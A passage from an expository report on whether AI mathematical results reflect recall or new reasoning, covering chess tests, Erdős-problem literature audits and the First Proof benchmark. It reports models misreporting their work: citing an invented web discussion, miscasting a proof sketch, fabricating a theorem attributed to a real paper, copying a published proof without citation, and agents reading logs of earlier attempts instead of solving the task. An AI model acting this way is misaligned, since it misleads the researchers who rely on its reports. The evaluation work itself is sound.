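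There are also signs that the models could do more than they did with the direct prompt. Gemini's score on the new problems rose from 29.3% to 54.0% when the prompt told it to explore four standard methods. On the easy problems, each model corrected more than half of its failures after seeing strings that its automaton got wrong. On the hard ones, however, between 39% and 54% of the failures remained after three increasingly explicit hints. The team's published script limits each answer to 4,000 tokens, which leaves little room to work out a large table. A failure under these conditions suggests that the model relied on familiar patterns when it solved the easier problems, but it doesn't show that the model can't solve the problem with more time or a different prompt.

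### Moving away from familiar positions

In chess, a tester can vary familiarity by degrees, because databases record how often strong players have reached a position. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) uses three groups of 500 positions. Those in the most familiar group had each occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of masters' games. For the intermediate group, the researchers played ten random legal moves for each side and kept positions absent from the database. For the least familiar group, they placed both kings and up to ten other pieces per side on the board at random.

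Each model received a position in standard notation and had to name the best move. A chess engine, Stockfish, measured how much value the move gave away, in hundredths of a pawn. An illegal move counted as a loss of 1,000, the maximum. These are the results for the two newest models, both at their lowest reasoning setting:

| Positions | Gemini 3 Flash: illegal moves | Gemini 3 Flash: average loss | Claude Opus 4.6: illegal moves | Claude Opus 4.6: average loss |
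|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.2% | 14 | 2.2% | 35 |
| After random moves | 8.2% | 207 | 17.0% | 434 |
| Random placement | 51.6% | 729 | 72.0% | 830 |

The illegal moves are the best evidence of recall. A weak move in a strange position might only mean that the position is difficult, but the rules of chess are the same in every position, so a player who has learned them should be able to follow them anywhere. These models mostly could not. Their skill in openings evidently depended a great deal on having seen similar positions.

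Even so, difficulty explains part of the pattern. In an ordinary opening, most natural-looking moves are legal, but a random position may have the king in check from an unexpected direction. In one example from the study, three language models suggested illegal moves while White's king was in check, and at least two of them had overlooked the check. Leela Chess Zero, an engine that taught itself by playing, never made an illegal move, but its average loss ranged from 4 to 54 across the three groups. The study had no human players for comparison. It also limited Claude's answers to 1,024 tokens, and 200 of its 500 answers on the randomly placed positions reached that limit. Excluding those 200, Claude's rate of illegal moves on these positions was 54.3%.

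With moderate reasoning, GPT-5's average loss fell by 77% in familiar positions and by 65% in those with randomly placed pieces, where it still lost 299 per move, about the value of a knight or bishop. It used about 3,400 tokens on a familiar position and 17,000 on a random one. Pleiss and colleagues take the smaller relative gain per token in random positions as a sign that reasoning mainly amplifies memorisation. But GPT-5 cannot have recalled a good move for a position that had almost certainly never occurred before, so the 65% reduction seems to be evidence of some ability beyond recall, even if that ability was unreliable.

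The newest models in the chess, automata and riddle studies date from late 2025 and early 2026, and most answered with little or no reasoning. Where a study compared generations or reasoning settings, the newer model or the longer reasoning usually failed less often. For example, the share of illegal chess moves fell from 74.7% for GPT-3.5 to 41.5% for GPT-4o and 33.8% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. These failure rates are therefore a poor guide to the systems that produced the mathematical results of late 2026. The tests remain useful because a tester can always generate fresh positions or automata for a new model.

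### Solutions that differ from the published one

A research problem can have many acceptable answers, so a tester can also check whether the model's solution matches the published one. *AInstein* (Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, 2025) did this with 1,214 papers accepted at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. A model rewrote each paper's abstract as a problem statement without the solution. Another model proposed a solution without searching the web and revised it in response to criticism, and a model acting as judge scored the result. With GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, as the solver, the system succeeded on 70% to 74% of the problems in the main comparison but matched the published approach on only 17% to 19%. The team concluded that the models were solving problems rather than recalling solutions.

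The low rate of matches is weaker evidence against recall than it seems. A solution that differs from the published one is probably not recalled from that paper, but it may be recalled from another. For the problem of making a network's confidence estimates more reliable, the paper used an unusual approach based on spiking neural networks, which imitate the pulses of nerve cells. The models instead proposed established probabilistic methods. The team judged these proposals sound, but the models must have met such methods many times in training. A match could also be either recall or rediscovery, because GPT-OSS-120B's training data runs to June 2024 and some of the papers may have been online by then.

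A different solution may also be a poor one. Nobody carried out the proposals, so "success" means that the judge model rated them feasible and complete. When the team switched to another judge model, GPT-OSS-120B's success rate rose from 74% to 84%, so the figure depends substantially on the choice of judge.

The team also compared solutions to problems from papers submitted to ICLR 2026, which were too recent for the models to have read. Twenty researchers saw a model's solution beside the published one, or two models' solutions side by side, without knowing the source. Excluding ties, they thought the model's solution solved the problem better than the human one in 73.5% of cases and was more original in 65.2%. These results are better evidence that the models were not recalling the published answers. But the researchers agreed with one another only modestly, at 0.24 on a scale where 0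 is chance and 1 is full agreement. They also judged only descriptions of the solutions, which can look convincing even if the solutions don't work.

One problem the models failed to solve came from a paper that speeds up AI agents by borrowing a trick from computer processors, which run ahead on a guess and discard the work if the guess was wrong. The models suggested storing earlier results and compiling the code more efficiently, but not running ahead on a guess. Mishra and colleagues found that models generally struggled when a solution had to come from a distant field. This was a limit of the fairly small models they tested, since the later disproof of the unit-distance conjecture depended on bringing in an idea from a distant field.

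### Searching and tracing the training text

The most direct check for recall is to look for the answer in the training text. Developers of leading models keep that text private, so outsiders usually have to search the web instead. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, searched for 513 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam. For 13.8% of them, the results contained much of the question's wording together with the correct answer. Such a match shows that a model could have recalled the answer, but not that it did. Finding no match is even less informative, because a search returns only a few pages and the model may have read the solution in different wording.

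A tester can also look for signs in the model's behaviour that it has seen a question before. Reddy and Karmakar hid one of the wrong options in each question and asked the model to fill it in. A model that has never seen the question has little basis for guessing the exact wording, but six models reproduced it exactly in 14.2% of cases on average.

The study's headline figure is much higher, with signs of memorisation in 72.5% of questions, because it includes partial matches and questions in which the model supplied a missing word. A model can often infer a missing word from the rest of the sentence, so this figure probably overstates memorisation. The models were also fairly old, and one of them, DeepSeek-R1, scored only 29% on a set of four-option questions, which suggests that something went wrong with its answers.

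Researchers with access to the training text can estimate which documents an answer depends on. Ruis and colleagues did this in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), using two models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Their method approximates how much less likely an answer would be if a given document had been missing from training. They used it to rank about five million documents for each of a set of factual questions and simple math questions.

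The answer to a factual question appeared among the most influential documents for roughly 55% of the questions with the smaller model and about 30% with the larger one. The answer to a mathematical question rarely appeared there. The influential documents instead tended to show how to solve problems of that kind, for example with a formula or code. A document that influenced one mathematical question also tended to influence others that needed the same procedure. The models had apparently learned a method from many examples and then applied it to new numbers. That goes beyond recalling an answer, but the method still came from the training text. Five million documents are a small sample of what the models had read, so an answer missing from the sample could be in the rest.

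If the decisive step of a proof can be traced to a document in the model's training text, the model very likely recalled it. Failing to find such a document is much weaker evidence against recall, unless the search covers the whole training text and can recognise the same idea in different notation.

### Training a model only on old text

A model that has read nothing written after a certain year cannot recall later discoveries. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed training a system only on knowledge up to 1911 and testing whether it can arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915 (*DeepMind CEO*, Asia Business Daily). He would count success as artificial general intelligence. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar test for known scientific breakthroughs in general. Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind doubts that language models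 have what the test requires. In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), he argues that they lack a mechanism for inventing new explanatory hypotheses, and uses general relativity as the main example.

If the training text were clean, success would be very strong evidence, because the model would have almost no chance of succeeding by recall. Failure would be much harder to interpret. Modern models learn from trillions of tokens, and far less old text survives in digital form, so a model might fail because it had too little to learn from.

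Several groups have built such models. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913 (*A Language Model from 1913*, 2026). They compared it with others, including GPT-1900 and the larger talkie-1930, both named for their cut-off years. The Ranke-4B models have cut-offs between 1913 and 1946, and *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents models trained on Polish text from before 1918.

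These models are far from ready for Hassabis's test. On an easy set of school science questions, where guessing would give about 25%, TypewriterLM scored 43.3% and talkie-1930 scored 55.8%. Qwen3-4B, a modern model smaller than either, scored 77.4%. On a harder set, TypewriterLM scored 27.9%, barely better than guessing. Part of the gap comes from modern wording. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a test of everyday common sense in the style of the 1800s, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36% to 40%, while Qwen3-4B's fell from 66% to 54%, which was still higher. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) mentions a recent attempt at the 1911 test called *Machina Mirabilis*. A failure by a model of this quality would be almost no evidence of what a stronger one could do.

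Hindsight can enter such a model in several ways. Scanned books contain modern additions, and one model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 produced the phrase "Digitized by Google". Library catalogues may list a journal under the year of its first issue, so later volumes pass a filter meant to exclude them. TypewriterLM gave answers that mentioned the founding of Czecho-Slovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, and Luo and colleagues traced both to volumes misdated in this way. Talkie-1930 could name the person who was US president in 1936.

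Later training can also introduce modern knowledge. To answer questions rather than continue a text, a model needs examples of questions and answers, and developers often have a modern model write them. GPT-1900 was trained on such examples. TypewriterLM's training data included an answer only if its words came from the old source passage or from a short list of grammatical words. A modern model, Claude Opus, still wrote the questions for the first thousand examples, which people then checked for hindsight.

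To measure what had leaked, Luo and colleagues asked the models about 1,744 historical events. By the lenient scoring, one version of TypewriterLM could describe 0.6% of the events after its cut-off, or about seven of 1,168. But it could describe only 20.3% of the events before its cut-off, so it evidently cannot describe most of what its training text covers. If it describes leaked events at the same rate, the text covered about 0.6 ÷ 20.3, or 3%, of the later events, which is roughly 35. For a test on relativity, one physics book with the wrong date could be enough to spoil the result. The tester can also introduce hindsight through the question, because whoever chooses the observations to show a 1911 model already knows which ones led Einstein to the theory.

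An easier approach compares how one modern model does on material from before and after its own cut-off date. *InquiTree* (2026) did this with research papers, found a decline after the cut-off, and concluded that competence on standard benchmarks may often come from interpolation. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) found no such decline. It gave question generators astronomy literature up to 2010, 2015, 2020 or 2024, then checked which of their questions later papers had answered. The main generator's score stayed flat even for the period after its model's training data ended. But its questions were so broad that knowing about later papers would hardly have improved them, so the flat score is only weak evidence that the model wasn't relying on memory.

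Testers can avoid the problem of old text by inventing a world with its own laws, as *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* also suggests. A model that works out an invented law by experiment cannot have read it anywhere, though it may still recognise a familiar type of law. ARIA (2026), Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, tested agents in simulated worlds with hidden rules. In early runs, some agents found logs of previous attempts and tried to read them instead of rediscovering the rules. Inventing the problem is therefore not enough if an agent can reach records of earlier attempts to solve it.

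## Checking that the problem was unsolved

Solving a supposedly open problem is good evidence of ability beyond recall only if the problem was unsolved. Specialists sometimes believe a problem is open because they haven't seen the paper that settled it. The best evidence on how this happens comes from a list of Paul Erdős's problems.

### What "open" means on the Erdős list

Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed thousands of questions, mainly in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory. He scattered them through more than 1,500 papers and many letters. The mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting them in 2023 because he found it hard to keep track of which ones had been solved, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). His website, Erdős Problems, gives each problem a status, such as "open" or "proved", and a place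 for comments. In *Erdős problems in the AI era* (2026), Willems counted 1,221 problems on the list on 17 October 2026, 576 of them resolved.

"Open" on this site means that Bloom knows of no solution. In the site's FAQ, he tells readers not to assume that an "unsolved" problem is in fact unsolved. Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, two mathematicians who contributed to Bubeck, Coester and colleagues (2025), *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, take "open" to mean that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution without finding one. As a graduate student, Sawhney spent some time on problem 490 and recommended it to other students before finding that a 1976 paper had solved it. The paper was hard to find by searching because its title, "On a problem of P. Erdős", doesn't identify the problem.

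It can also be unclear whether a problem counts as solved. In a February 2026 discussion archived by the Lean community (2026), Bloom said that this is often a matter of taste. For example, someone may prove a statement for all large enough integers but leave a finite computation that nobody has carried out.

### The announcement of October 2025

In October 2025 Sawhney gave GPT-5 Pro a screenshot of problem 339. The problem comes from a 100-page paper that about 700 later papers cite, and a person would have needed a very long time to go through them all. GPT-5 Pro found a published solution on its first attempt. Sawhney told Scientific American that he then contacted Sellke, who had recently joined OpenAI. They had GPT-5 search for solutions to every problem the site listed as open, and it found papers that solved nine more.

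The first announcements were fairly careful. Sellke described the ten problems as "listed as open", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, then posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". The Decoder noted that this sounded as if GPT-5 had produced the proofs itself. Bloom called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation". According to Slashdot, he explained that "open" meant only that he knew of no paper with a solution, and that GPT-5 had found such papers. Weil deleted the post. The November paper by Bubeck, Weil and colleagues credits GPT-5 with locating previously published solutions to the ten problems.

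Erdős's name probably made the misunderstanding worse. Many of his problems are obscure, but the headline of Fortune's *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (2025) describes them as famous.

### What a literature find is worth

Some of GPT-5's finds required more than matching words. Problem 515 concerns a function f of a complex variable and asks whether there is a path to infinity along which the integral of |f|^(−λ) is finite for every λ > 0. A 1984 paper settles it without mentioning Erdős or his question. It deals with integrals of e^(−F), where F belongs to a broad class called subharmonic functions. The function λ log|f| belongs to this class, and

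e^(−λ log|f|) = |f|^(−λ),

so the paper's theorem covers Erdős's question. The reader also has to check the paper's definition of "subharmonic", because log|f| goes to minus infinity wherever f is zero and some definitions might exclude that.

For Erdős problem 750, GPT-5 added a step to a published result it had found. The question is whether a certain kind of graph exists in which any m vertices include nearly m/2 with no edges between them. The paper GPT-5 found describes a similar graph in which any m vertices include nearly m that split into two groups, with no edges inside either group. GPT-5 noticed that the larger group must contain at least half of those vertices, which partly answers the question.

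Finds like these save mathematicians from working on questions that someone has already answered. Scientific American reported that AI tools had helped reclassify about 100 problems as solved since that October, mostly through literature searches. But such finds are weak evidence that a model can solve new problems, because the main argument was already in the paper. A model that could only search and read would succeed about as often as one that could also do research, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1, or slightly higher where the model had to add a deduction.

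### The Aletheia audit

In December 2025 Google DeepMind ran its agent Aletheia on all 700 problems that Bloom's site then listed as open. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, reported what happened to the answers, including the failures:

| Stage | Number | Share of the 700 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems tried | 700 | 100% |
| Answers that Aletheia's own checker thought might be correct | 212 | 30.3% |
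| Answers that people could clearly mark right or wrong | 200 | 28.6% |
| Technically correct answers | 63 | 9.0% |
| Correct answers to the question Erdős intended | 13 | 1.9% |
| Answers with no known earlier solution | 4 | 0.6% |

Fifty of the 63 technically correct answers addressed a question that Erdős had not meant to ask. Sometimes a condition had gone missing from the problem, but more often Aletheia had chosen the wrong meaning of a technical term. The other 13 divide as follows:

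- New solutions to a whole problem: 652 and 1051.
- New solutions to part of a problem: 654 and 1040.
- Rediscoveries, where Aletheia worked out a solution and people later found an earlier one: 397, 659, 935 and 1089.
- Literature finds: 333, 591, 705, 992 and 1105.

Problem 654 shows why some solutions count as partial. The question is whether, among n points with no four on a circle, some point must have nearly n different distances to the others. Aletheia placed the points on two perpendicular lines so that no point had more than about 3n/4 different distances. But in other papers Erdős also required that no three points lie on a line, and Aletheia's answer to that version was wrong.

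The audit's current count is four new solutions and nine that were already in the literature. The paper's abstract gives the earlier count of five and eight, and *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, repeats those figures. The team reclassified problem 935 a week after the paper appeared, because Wouter van Doorn, a frequent contributor to Bloom's site, recognised the argument as one he had already posted there.

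Before its final literature check, the team counted nine apparently new solutions. The count fell to five as the team searched the literature and consulted outside experts, and then to four. The drop from nine to five came from clarifying what was already in the literature, not from errors in the mathematics. Of the 13 supposedly open problems that the AI system answered correctly, only four still appeared to have new solutions.

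A model is more likely to succeed on a problem that somebody has already solved, because the problem is probably easier and the solution may be on the web or in the training text. Forgotten solutions can therefore be much rarer on the whole list than among the model's successes, where the audit found them for nine of thirteen. Suppose that only 35 of the 700 problems have forgotten solutions, and that a model correctly answers 25% of those but only 0.6% of the other 665. It would then solve about nine of the first group and four of the second, so forgotten solutions would exist for 5% of the list but about 69% of the model's successes. Checking a random sample of the list would greatly underestimate the risk that a problem the model appears to have solved already had a solution.

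The four new solutions were also modest. Problem 652 follows directly from a published theorem, and Feng and colleagues judged that none of the new results would make a research paper by itself. They think it plausible that people had found all of them before and not bothered to publish. If so, the model could not have copied them from the written record, but they were well within human reach. These figures describe an agent from December 2025. Newer systems solve harder problems, which are less likely to have a forgotten solution, so the share of false discoveries has probably fallen.

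### Why rediscoveries are hard to classify

A rediscovery could show that a model solved a problem for itself, or that it reproduced a solution it had read without identifying the source. For problem 397, which matches an earlier Chinese Olympiad question, the evidence fits both. The problem involves the number of ways to choose m things from 2m, which is 6 for m = 2, 20 for m = 3 and 70 for m = 4. Erdős asked whether only finitely many pairs of sets of different values of m give equal products. Aletheia gave a formula for infinitely many pairs, the first of which is {3, 4, 50} and {2, 6, 49}. One can check this by hand. The value for m = 50 is 3.96 times the value for m = 49, the value for m = 6 is 924, and

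20 × 70 × 3.96 = 5,544 = 6 × 924.

GPT-5.2 Pro later produced the same counterexample. Two systems from different companies might agree because both had read about the Olympiad problem, or because the problem has one natural solution.

Aletheia's solution to Problem 1089 looks more like recall. The problem is to find how many points in d-dimensional space guarantee at least n different distances between them, and in particular whether that number, divided by d^(n−1), approaches a limit as d grows. For n = 3, the limit is 1/2. Aletheia constructed a set of (d + 1)d/2 points with only two distances between them, and a 1983 theorem limits such sets to (d + 2)(d + 1)/2 points. In 100 dimensions these formulas give 5,050 and 5,151, so the number needed to force a third distance is between 5,051 and 5,152. Dividing these bounds by 100² gives 0.5051 and 0.5152, and both approach 1/2 as d grows.

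Bannai and Bannai had answered the question in a remark in a 1981 paper, apparently without knowing that Erdős had asked it. In its log, Aletheia never opens that paper but mentions the 1983 sequel many times. Feng and colleagues count the solution as a rediscovery under their definition, but they consider it a very likely case of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces something from its training text without attribution.

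Van Doorn had posted the construction for problem 935 in a comment on another problem's page on 20 November 2025, less than two weeks before Aletheia's run. Aletheia's underlying model could not have seen the comment in training, because its cut-off date was earlier, and the log shows that Aletheia did not open the page. But the argument is well known to experts and about as hard as an exercise for graduate students, so the model may have read similar ones elsewhere.

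Researchers can also set up a rediscovery on purpose. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI gave GPT-5 Pro the first version of a paper on gradient descent, a method for finding the lowest point of a function by taking repeated steps downhill. The paper was about how large the steps can be while ensuring that each lowers the function by no more than the one before. If L measures how fast the slope can change, the first version proved that steps of up to 1/L meet this condition, and a second version raised the limit to the best possible value, 1.75/L. Without searching the web, GPT-5 Pro proved 1.5/L by a different argument from the second version's. This weaker result made it less likely that the model was recalling the second version, since it would then presumably have given 1.75/L. As Bubeck and colleagues say, some experts could probably have reached 1.5/L within hours, so the experiment shows that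 the model could do fairly routine research.

### How to search for an earlier solution

The search should begin with the exact problem, including the definitions and every place where its author stated it. Bloom's site accurately copied problem 75 from a paper in which Erdős had misstated it, though he stated it correctly in two others. Anyone who searched only for the faulty version could have missed a solution to the intended problem, or credited a model with solving a problem that Erdős had not meant to pose.

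Next, the searcher should restate the problem in the vocabulary of other fields and ask whether it is a special case of something more general. This was necessary for Problem 515, because the paper that solved it used neither Erdős's name nor his terms. A language model can help by searching for the whole statement instead of guessed keywords. Sawhney and Sellke found GPT-5's references generally accurate and easy to check, though it sometimes overstated partial progress.

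Old and foreign-language papers need particular attention. Erdős and two co-authors posed problem 1043 and 15 other problems in a 1958 paper. Christian Pommerenke settled it in 1961 in a brief comment between two theorems, using work he had published in German two years earlier. Even the review of the 1961 paper in MathSciNet, the main database of mathematical reviews, does not mention the comment. The search should also extend beyond journals. For problems in the Aletheia audit, earlier solutions or closely related material turned up in a dissertation, a 2014 blog post, an Olympiad test and a comment on Bloom's own site.

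After searching the literature, the team should ask specialists, preferably from more than one field. Feng and colleagues found that checking the literature took longer than any other step, including checking the proofs. Their count of correct answers fell again when they showed the solutions privately to outside experts. A proof in Lean cannot replace this step, because it doesn't show whether someone had already proved the result.

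The model's reasoning also needs to be checked for sources. Its log may show that it opened a paper containing the answer, in which case the problem was already solved. A log that shows no such paper is weaker evidence, because a model can recall an argument without naming its source. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan, two computer scientists, discovered this when they asked GPT-5 about codes, which are sets of strings of 0s and 1s. They wanted to know how many constraints a code needs to exclude a certain family of patterns on n points. GPT-5 first claimed that the answer was about n, citing faulty arguments and an invented web discussion. When they objected, it gave an elegant proof that at least about n/2 constraints are necessary, and they found a construction that matched this bound exactly.

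They then learned that Noga Alon had published the same result almost three years earlier, and that GPT-5's proof of the lower bound was identical to his. The model had recalled the final argument, even though its false starts made it look as if it was working the problem out. When somebody later asked a fresh copy of GPT-5 Pro what it knew about the question, it named Alon's paper. Putting the bare question to a new session takes almost no effort, and anyone checking a claimed discovery should do it before announcing the result.

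Finally, other people need time to object. On Christmas Day 2025 Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate working with Liam Price, announced that GPT-5.2 had solved problem 333. He wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, it was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved by itself before any human had. According to Quanta Magazine, another user pointed out a few hours later that Erdős had published a solution in 1977. Aletheia had already found the same paper. Barreto admitted that he had made this kind of mistake twice and asked the site's members to put more effort into searching the literature.

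Barreto and Price's next claim has held up better. In January 2026 they used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 728, and nobody could find an earlier solution. Tao described it as new only "to the best of our knowledge" and noted that people had found similar results with similar proofs. Ten months later, Liu still lists the problem as having been open before GPT-5.2 Pro solved it. That no earlier solution has surfaced is some evidence that none exists, because so many people were by then checking AI solutions to Erdős problems. It would be much weaker evidence if nobody had been checking. The remark about problem 1089, for example, went unnoticed for 44 years.

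Failed searches are worth publishing too. Bloom, Terence Tao and others have posted on the site that language models could not find solutions to particular problems. Sawhney and Sellke call such a report a "soft certificate" that the literature probably contains no solution. The report is more useful if it records which models people used and how they phrased the question, since GPT-5 did not mention Alon's paper in one conversation but found it in another.

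### Tao's page of AI contributions

Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, started a public wiki page called *AI contributions to Erdős problems*, which others help maintain. The page lists separately the problems AI solved alone, the problems it solved together with people, literature searches, and translations of proofs into Lean. It also divides the solutions by AI alone according to whether a later search found a complete earlier solution, a partial one, or nothing comparable. An entry can therefore change category when someone finds an earlier solution, even if nobody has found an error in the proof.

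Tao warns on the page that the problems differ enormously in difficulty, that an "open" status is provisional, and that people report successes more readily than failures. The number of entries is therefore a poor measure of what AI can do. One problem can also appear in several rows, so *From Solvers to Research* counted distinct problems separately from rows within each category. On Tao's advice, Feng and colleagues gave prominence to the 137 flawed answers among the 200 they graded.

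The categories also help describe problems that were neither clearly solved nor clearly unsolved. For many of the problems that AI solved alone, people later found a published proof of a very similar result by a similar method. The exact statement was new in those cases, but the model may have needed only a small change to an existing proof.

### Why fame makes a forgotten solution less likely

A forgotten solution is much less likely for a famous problem. Many people would recognise the answer if they saw it, and whoever found it would have had good reason to announce it. For example, specialists had known about the unit-distance conjecture for 80 years and generally believed it was true before an OpenAI model disproved it, so an earlier disproof would have been news. Bannai and Bannai had no such reason to draw attention to their remark.

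A full solution to a famous problem is unlikely to have been overlooked, but an obscure paper may still contain the decisive step, and few people may have known that it was relevant. The question itself must be well known, not just the person who asked it. A problem that Erdős mentioned once and no later paper discusses needs a much more thorough search than one that specialists have returned to for decades.

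## Checking that the answer had not leaked

A model can have access to an answer that nobody has published. The person who set the problem may have solved it privately and discussed it with a chatbot, or a rival team may have accidentally revealed which approach is working. Anyone judging a claimed discovery therefore needs to know what information could have reached the model and when.

### How an answer can reach a model

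An answer, or part of one, can arrive by five routes:

- Training text: the decisive step may be somewhere specialists would not look, such as a draft on a researcher's homepage.
- User conversations: people who discuss unpublished work with a chatbot are giving it to the company that runs the chatbot. According to Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem*, OpenAI may train on conversations from personal accounts unless the user opts out, while it excludes business accounts by default.
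- Web search: an agent can find a solution during the task, even one that appeared after the model's cut-off date.
- Hints in the prompt: "prove that" tells the model that a statement is true, whereas "prove or disprove" does not. A person who suggests going back to an earlier approach gives away more.
- News: a report that somebody has solved the problem shows that it can be solved, and a report of the method shows where to look.

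It is easy to underestimate how much news about a solution is worth. Suppose there are 20 ways to attack a problem, only one works, and each costs $3 million to explore. A company that tries them in random order would spend $31.5 million on average, while one that knows which works would spend $3 million. Hearing only that somebody has solved the problem doesn't make the search cheaper, but it shows that the search can succeed, which may decide whether the company starts at all.

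### First Proof: ten unpublished problems

Mathematicians can prevent most of these leaks by using an unpublished problem whose solution its author has kept private. Eleven mathematicians did this in February 2026 in a project called First Proof. Each of their ten problems had come up in one author's research, and that author had a proof of about five pages or less (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, *First Proof*, 2026). Most of the problems were lemmas, the smaller results that support a larger theorem.

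The organisers first tried about 20 problems on commercial models. They dropped any problem for which a model found an earlier answer that the authors had not known about, and took at most one problem from each contributor. They then published the ten problems and posted encrypted answers, which fixed the answers in advance without revealing them. They decrypted the answers about a week later, on 13 February.

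The trial runs themselves could have caused a leak. The organisers turned off the setting that lets companies train on conversations, but they noted that Google would still keep the conversations for three days and OpenAI for 30.

In the organisers' own tests, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think, the best public models they tried, produced correct solutions only to problems 9 and 10. Both problems were closely related to published work. Problem 9 was a four-way version of a theorem about three-way arrays of numbers, which Joe Kileel, who wrote the problem, had published with others in 2024. In the run that solved it, the model was told not to search the web, and its proof differed from Kileel's, but it may have read the 2024 paper in training.

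Problem 10 asked for a faster way to solve a large system of equations. The best AI solution was more efficient than that of Tamara Kolda, who wrote the problem, and contained an insight she had missed. She then searched for the idea and found it in an existing paper.

A third problem had leaked more directly, because Martin Hairer had posted a short sketch of a proof of problem 1 on his homepage. GPT-5.2 Pro found the sketch and wrongly cited it as a detailed proof. Although the organisers had kept their answers private, useful material for at least three of the ten problems was already public.

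Some of the failures suggest that the models relied on familiar methods. For problem 3, Lauren Williams asked for a random process whose long-run behaviour follows a certain formula, but whose rules don't use that formula. The models answered with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method that builds such a process from almost any formula, but uses the formula in the process's rules.

OpenAI also ran an unreleased model on all ten problems. According to *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI at first thought six of the solutions were probably correct, but withdrew its claim to problem 2 after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. That left problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10. The solutions to 4 and 6 are the best evidence that the model can do more than recall, because the organisers reported no earlier solution to either and the public models had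 made no real progress on them.

The model had some human help, though. OpenAI's researchers sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked promising, asked for clearer proofs after hearing from experts, and chose the best of several attempts. Williams asked how anyone could tell the researchers' contribution from the AI's, according to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*.

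The organisers did not formally grade the February round, so it has no official score. *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Williams later estimated that AI had solved six to eight of the problems. The estimate counts problems solved by any system, with whatever help it received.

### The second round of First Proof

For the second round, which ended in June 2026, the organisers ran every test themselves. They accepted only public models and harnesses built on them. Each system received ten new problems and had 24 hours to solve them without further human input. The people who wrote the problems had promised not to discuss them with any AI system whose provider kept data (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*).

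Thirty specialists refereed the solutions without knowing which system had written them. Two or three of them read each solution, and the organisers then rated it as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or rejected. The top two ratings counted as a pass:

| System | Main model | Problems passed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zürich and Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 of 9 | $3,186 |
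| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 of 10 | $1,014 |

Together the systems passed seven of the ten problems. ProofCouncil has only nine results because repeated server errors stopped it from answering problem 6, and technical faults also disrupted Momus. The UCLA harness cost 41 times as much as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro alone but passed the same five problems.

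These scores are not a success rate for typical research lemmas. The organisers had tried the problems on several slightly weaker models in April, and none of those models solved any of the final ten. They had also discarded two candidate problems because a model's answer or search showed that the result followed quickly from the literature. The scores don't show whether AI improved after February either, because both the problems and the rules had changed.

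An answer could pass without being complete. Problem 3 asked for which probabilities p an inequality holds, and the authors had proved it only for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. ProofCouncil received a pass even though it missed that result. It proved the inequality for other values, including a family that the referees thought was new.

Nature described this round as the first formally graded test on research-level problems that were absent from the training data. Problem 2 shows how much the training data can still matter. Its author, Richard Schwartz, had recently proved that a paper Möbius band, a strip joined into a loop with a half twist, must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide. For First Proof, he replaced the paper with flat triangles that could stretch or shrink in certain ways, so his published theorem no longer applied. He thought a good graduate student who knew his proof could solve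 the new problem fairly quickly, but someone who didn't might need years.

Three systems solved it, all by adapting Schwartz's published proof. ProofCouncil followed parts of his paper line by line and kept his labels T, B, D and H, but never cited it. No solution to the problem had been published before, but the decisive idea was already in Schwartz's paper. The systems did more than copy an answer, because they had to understand the proof well enough to adapt it to a different kind of map. Still, Schwartz's estimate suggests that most of the difficulty was in the part they borrowed.

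Problem 5 is better evidence that ProofCouncil did new work. The task was to determine whether a randomly disturbed equation can settle into more than one long-run pattern. The three authors had needed four to five weeks to prove that it cannot. ProofCouncil proved this with a stronger intermediate result and a different argument, which a leaked copy of the human solution would not have supplied. All three referees rated its proof essentially flawless.

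No system made substantial progress on problem 4. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro invented a theorem almost identical to the one it had to prove, attributed it to an earlier paper by the problem's author, and derived the answer from it. The paper contains no such theorem, but a reader who trusted the citation might have concluded that the answer had leaked.

### TheoPhysEval: unpublished calculations in physics

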